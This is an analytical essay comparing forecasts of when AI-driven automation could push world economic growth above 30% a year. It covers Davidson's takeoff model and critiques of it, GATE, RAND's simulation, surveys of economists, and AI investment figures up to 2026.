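Users set the training requirement for all tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20% of tasks. The code works out every other level from these two numbers, using a fixed pattern. The critic who read the code showed that raising the requirement for the hardest tasks can therefore lower it for the easiest. Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more training than Davidson assumed, but keeps his estimate for the first 20%. The requirement rises to 1e39 and the gap to 10 million. The code stretches the whole pattern in both directions, so the easiest tasks need less training. AI then reaches 6% of tasks, the point of wake-up, about two and a half years sooner, and spending accelerates sooner too.

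The critic rewrote the code so that the early milestones no longer depend on the late ones. In the rewritten version, the same change in assumptions left the date of wake-up where it was, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. In another test, the critic assumed that a trick would take AI almost directly from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. This brought full automation forward by just over a year in Davidson's version and by 3.4 years in the rewritten one.

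Davidson answers that if difficulty is bunched together above 20%, it is probably more bunched together below 20% too. This is a reasonable argument for some link between the two ranges, but not for the particular link in the code. Davidson had also written that getting from 1% to 20% of tasks might take at least as large an increase in training as getting from 20% to 100%, but his best-guess settings make it smaller. Adjusting the rewritten code to match what he wrote brought full automation forward by a little over two years. Errors of this size matter when choosing between 2039 and 2041, but they are small compared with the effect of the training requirement.

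The critic's broader complaint is that the model counts the tasks that existed when Davidson built it, and automating them could leave people busy with new tasks that AI can't yet do. Davidson suggested including such tasks in the training requirement and assuming stronger bottlenecks. But then the requirement depends on which tasks exist when AI meets it, and therefore on the date the model is supposed to predict.

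### Kannegieter's case for later dates

Trent Kannegieter argued for later dates in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. Two of his five arguments are about whether more computing is enough. He expected lawsuits and large amounts of AI-written text to reduce the supply of good training data, and he doubted that language models could reason about unfamiliar situations. The best program at the time solved 31% of a set of abstract visual puzzles on which people averaged 84%. Davidson replied that artificial data might be better than random text from the internet, and that abstract reasoning might come with scale. Events have so far favoured Davidson. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that larger training runs have continued to bring predictable improvements, with one extra jump around 2024, when developers began to let models think for longer.

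Kannegieter's third argument is that China might invade Taiwan, where TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. He estimated that rivals would need about 20 months to catch up. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 40% chance at the time of a full-scale invasion by 2035, so the expected delay was about eight months. A commenter added that new American factories would make Taiwan less critical after about five years.

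The most technical argument is about how much extra researchers speed up progress. The model raises research effort to the power of 0.7, so doubling the effort speeds up progress by about 62%. Kannegieter preferred a power of 0.1, at which doubling the effort adds only 7%. He cited estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning, and argued that rival companies and countries duplicate one another's work. In the online version, this change delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter found that the delay is only two years with Davidson's aggressive settings and three with his or her own. Davidson's ranking of the inputs misses this dependence on other settings because it varies one input at a time and keeps the rest at their best guesses. Epoch AI itself calls that analysis superficial.

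Davidson gave three reasons to keep a milder penalty. First, his spending figures already represent growth in the number of researchers, so they exclude the salary increases that make extra spending look less productive. Second, a growing field has to hire weaker researchers, whereas extra copies of an AI are as good as the first. Third, if adding researchers helps so little, developers could run fewer AI copies at much higher speed, which would increase AI's contribution just as full automation approaches.

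Kannegieter's remaining argument is the most relevant to the 30% date. The model assumes that AI produces at least as much as the people it replaces, but a firm will accept worse work if it is cheap enough. Kannegieter imagines a trader who earns a bank $150,000 a year on a $100,000 salary. A program that earns $140,000 and needs no salary is much more profitable, so the bank switches even though its revenue falls. He also doubts that displaced workers will all find equally productive jobs. He suggests that a change the model treats as doubling output might raise it by only 50%.

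Davidson agreed that his assumptions about GDP were "aggressive and unrealistic", but didn't think this would change the results much. AI progress depends more on the share of GDP that people invest in it than on the size of GDP. This is a good defence of the date for full automation, but not of the date for 30% growth, which depends on output itself. If output doubled over two years, it would grow 41% a year, but if it rose by only 50%, it would grow 22% a year, below the 30% threshold.

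## How the date compares with other models and with the economy up to 2026

### Epoch's GATE model and RAND's simulation

Epoch's later model, GATE, can be used to test one of Kannegieter's doubts, because it has an option in which people who lose tasks to AI never move to other tasks. GATE has the same feedback loop as the Full Takeoff Model, but it calculates how much AI spending would be worthwhile, whereas Davidson chose how fast that spending would grow.

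Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth in GATE's default run can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year when AI has automated about 50–70% of tasks. Davidson's simplified formula puts that threshold at 60%, the middle of the range. The two models share too many assumptions for this to count as independent confirmation. In both, AI labour can grow as fast as computing does, and GATE's bottlenecks are only slightly stronger than Davidson's (its default setting converts to an elasticity of about 0.61, while his elasticity is two thirds).

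In GATE's default run, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch therefore added three optional settings that slow growth. One lowers investment because AI developers don't capture all the value they create. Another makes investors unsure how far automation can go, with even odds that it can never exceed 30% of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks, so the tasks AI can't do hold back growth more. With all three on, growth is about 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century. Explosive growth then arrives only around full automation.

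In Davidson's results, growth passes 30% a year about two years before full automation. Adding the features of GATE that slow growth would remove most of that lead, which alone would move the 30% date from about 2041 to about 2043. Weaker investment would also delay full automation.

GATE is a poor guide to the date. Epoch AI warns that its numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns. For example, in the default run, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of GWP. Allowing for the value that developers can't capture barely changes this, and adding investor uncertainty lowers it only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including expected regulation and the unknown cost of robots, but they can't identify the main one. They accept that investors may see something the model gets wrong.

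*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates the years 2025 to 2045 and projects much slower growth. In its "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In its "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers entirely, and firms can copy it as needed. Agent World grows by 4–6% a year on average, 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World, though the median difference is 2.6 points.

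Sytsma's model produces slower growth than GATE and the Full Takeoff Model, even though it includes AI's contribution to research in general, which they both leave out. Much of the difference comes from investment. GATE sets spending at the level that pays best, while Sytsma treats the investment rate as uncertain, along with the number of AI agents that a given amount of computing can run. These two inputs affect the results most. In about 2% of runs, the agents are so inefficient and so short of computing that Tool World grows faster than Agent World. When agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World is growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045.

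A 20-year average can also be low even if growth surges near the end. An economy that grew by 3% for 18 years and by 30% for two would average 5.4%, within Agent World's range. If growth jumped from 3% to 30% in 2041 and stayed there until 2045, the average would be 7.9%. Sytsma's average is therefore lower than Davidson's date implies, but it is compatible with 30% growth in the early 2040s.

### The arguments for and against explosive growth

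In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. They count growth as explosive only if GWP rises 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so recovery from a disaster doesn't qualify.

One of the arguments in favour is the feedback between ideas and output from Davidson's 2021 report. Another is that, even without new ideas, society can expand its workforce by more than 30% a year just by reinvesting its output, if AI workers are cheap enough to build. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, growth passes 30% if the economy saves about 20% of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though the price of computing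 halves roughly every two and a half years. Their remaining argument is that rapid automation could cause a temporary surge in growth, which is how growth first passes 30% in Davidson's model.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge regulation unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect it to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, because the economic and military rewards for breaking the rules would be so large. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, but smugglers took both abroad and the government gave up by the 1840s. Those bans still lasted for decades, however. Regulation could delay explosive growth without preventing it, and a delay of even ten years would matter a great deal for the date when growth passes 30% a year.

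Land and energy leave considerable room for growth. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use, and built-up land could expand about a hundredfold. Even if output needed land in strict proportion, that expansion would allow about 17 years of growth at 30%. Machines and buildings are a more immediate constraint. The best precedent is China, which has sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at around 15%, half the 30% rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that rate, which is plausible but unprecedented.

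Slow automation could also keep growth below 30% a year. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years averages only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth would be uneven, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones that limit output. If they are right, strong bottlenecks would delay explosive growth and make it more sudden, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that any probability below 20% is unreasonably low. Full automation arrives before 2100 in 89% of Davidson's simulations. If only half of those led to explosive growth, the chance of it by 2100 would be about 45%, and the median date would fall in the next century. The 2041 date therefore depends on nothing outside the model preventing or delaying explosive growth.

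### What economists and AI researchers expect

Davidson discounted an earlier survey of growth experts because it hadn't mentioned AI. That objection doesn't apply to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its participants, including 69 economists, forecast US growth under several scenarios. In the most rapid one, by 2030 AI outperforms all software engineers, matches highly competent chief executives, and controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in this scenario, with an 80% range for 2050 of 1% to 7%.

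The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, but the question told them to assume it when forecasting growth, so doubt that AI will arrive doesn't explain their low forecasts. Some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. That delay is a good reason to expect ordinary growth in 2030, but a weaker reason to expect it in 2050, when AI of this kind would have existed for 20 years. Others cited the time it takes to build power plants and factories, or noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The lack of a precedent is a serious objection, although replacing most human labour would also be unprecedented.

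*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios that range from an extra 0.12% growth a year, derived from the economist Daron Acemoglu's work, to the 30% growth by the end of the decade that Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies Acemoglu's method to newer experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. This raises the estimated gain from AI to about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year. The calculation leaves out any effect of AI on research, so it excludes the feedback that makes growth accelerate in other growth models.

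AI researchers expect a long delay between AI's ability to do all work and its full use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey with a median of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even if output rose a hundredfold over those 69 years, it would grow by only 7% a year on average. But the answers are unstable, since the median for full automation was 2164 in a survey one year earlier.

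### Davidson's newer model

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the part of the feedback loop that Davidson's 2023 model left out. In the newer model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these two effects together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. The paper uses "explosive" to mean this acceleration, not growth above the 30% threshold.

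In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Output still heads towards infinity within six years, and growth would have to pass 30% on the way. In the 2023 model, much broader automation had to come first, so the newer result makes it more plausible that growth could pass 30% while people still do most of the work.

The simulation doesn't predict when AI will do all software research, and its result depends on automation continuing elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the acceleration if automation advances fast enough, but critics doubt that it will. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the theory of AI and growth, are also more cautious about the effect of automating research. They find that it might not dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas fully automating production would.

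### Investment and growth up to late 2026

In Davidson's simulations, the median date for wake-up is 2036.6, and world spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years. Real spending reached this pace a decade earlier. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year before. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives the company's forecast of $130 billion in total revenue for the next quarter, up 12% on this one. Nvidia expects growth of about 75% in its 2028 financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). At that rate, revenue would double in about 15 months, far faster than the three years in the simulations, though these figures cover only one company and higher prices may explain part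 of the rise.

AI already speeds up some of the work that matters most in Davidson's model. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles the speed of software engineers at leading AI companies. In an April 2026 survey, staff at one of these companies, Anthropic, estimated a speed-up of about four times, though this figure is probably too high. A study by the evaluation group METR found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%, which METR thinks is too low.

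World growth looks ordinary. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts it at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. Hou Xintong (2026) reports for the Chinese outlet Yicai that the IMF thinks AI investment is raising demand, but that it is too early to know whether it will also raise productivity. The investment is still small next to the world economy. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue rose by about $56 billion over the past year, or about $225 billion at an annual rate, which is about 0.2% of a world economy of over $100 trillion.

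GATE's default run gives 23% growth in 2027, so growth of 3.4% that year would clearly contradict it. Growth that low would be much weaker evidence against Davidson's model, whose median growth rate is 3% ten years before full automation and 9% five years before. The model would therefore show ordinary growth in 2026 if full automation were about a decade away. Delays in adoption could keep growth ordinary for longer.

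The growth figures are more of a problem for the earliest dates. Crox's settings imply 30% growth in 2028 or 2029, so growth would have to rise ninefold within a year or two of 2027. Such a jump is possible in Davidson's model but far from typical.

How much the early investment should move the date depends on why it is happening. In the model, investors respond to what AI can already do. If they are doing the same now, AI would be easier to develop than Davidson assumed, and it would make sense to move the whole sequence forward ten years, with growth passing 30% around 2031. But investors may be betting on abilities that AI doesn't yet have. Their money would still pay for larger training runs sooner, but AI would have as far to go as before, so the date would move by less than ten years. The IMF also warns that investment could fall sharply if investors lose confidence in AI's profits.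 The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. This suggests that customers already find AI valuable, although one company's revenue doesn't measure what share of the world's cognitive tasks AI could do.

### Is GDP the right thing to watch?

Kokotajlo thinks people rely too much on GWP when they forecast AI. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he argues that it could come years before growth changes. To speed up the world economy, firms need AI cheap enough to replace many workers, and they need time to build robots and factories. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day could help a political faction take power without any of this. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI out of the market.

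Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest, much of which happened before world growth visibly sped up. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, but most of his argument doesn't depend on it.

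The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues released in December 2025, forecasts AI capabilities rather than economic output. It builds on Davidson's approach by simulating how AI speeds up AI research, but it estimates the difficulty of automation from trends in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, whereas Davidson used comparisons with the brain. Its milestones include the full automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2026 update adds AI companies' revenue, but only to help predict when AI will automate coding. The forecasts assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. Turning them into a date for 30% growth would require separate assumptions about regulation, adoption and physical production.

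GDP has the advantage that people can agree on what it is. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers range from 4% to fourfold, even though this is one of the easier effects of AI to study. By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu found little systematic bias in early estimates of US GDP. They cite a calculation that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, which is too small an error to hide a tenfold rise in growth.
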